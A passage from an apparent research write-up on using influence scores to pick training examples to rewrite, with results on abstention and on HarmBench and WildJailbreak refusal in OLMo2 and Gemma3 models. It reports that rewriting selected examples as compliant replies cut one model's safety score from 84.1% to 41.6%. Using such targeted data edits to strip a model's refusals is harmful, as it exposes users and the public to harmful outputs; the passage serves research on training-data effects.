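The researchers found similar results when they tested OLMo2-7B's refusal of harmful requests. On the HarmBench benchmark, the model's safety score fell from 84.1% to 41.6% when they rewrote the supposedly helpful examples as compliant replies, and to 63.1% when they rewrote random examples. Deleting or upweighting examples left the score between 80% and 87%. However, on harmful prompts from another benchmark, WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples reduced safety almost as much as rewriting the supposedly helpful ones, and more than rewriting the supposedly harmful ones.

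### Choosing examples and predicting effects

These results support using influence to choose which examples to edit. On OLMo2-1B, influence produced larger lasting effects than the other selection methods tested, including training loss, gradient size and the inner product of gradients without the inverse Hessian.

These results do not validate the linear estimate, because upweighting influence predicts the effect of changing an example's weight, and changing weights worked unreliably. The sign of the influence also mattered less than one might expect from the formula. Rewriting examples from either end of the ranking increased abstention, and selecting by absolute influence worked about as well as using the sign. The researchers drew the new responses from fixed lists of templates, so perturbation influence did not determine their content.

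Part of the explanation may be that rewriting a response changes the training gradient much more than reweighting it does. In logistic regression, relabelling a well-fitted record has a far larger predicted effect than removing it. Similarly, training a model twice on a familiar response may add little, but replacing that response with a refusal trains the model towards a different output. If so, the linear estimate of the effect of reweighting could be correct, and the effect could still be too small to distinguish from training noise.

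The researchers calculated what amounts to a replacement estimate. They kept the original model's curvature and target gradient, replaced each response with a refusal, and recomputed the influence. The scores shifted towards more abstention, most of all for the supposedly harmful examples, many of whose scores changed sign. This shift agrees with the direction of the measured effects. In three of the four models, it also agrees with the larger final gain from rewriting the supposedly harmful examples, but in Gemma3-4B, rewriting the supposedly helpful examples worked better.

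The researchers treat this calculation as a diagnostic of the original model and did not compare the predicted size of the change with the result of retraining. A retraining test would need to make that comparison for many different sets of rewrites, using the same log-likelihood of abstaining responses for the predicted and measured changes.
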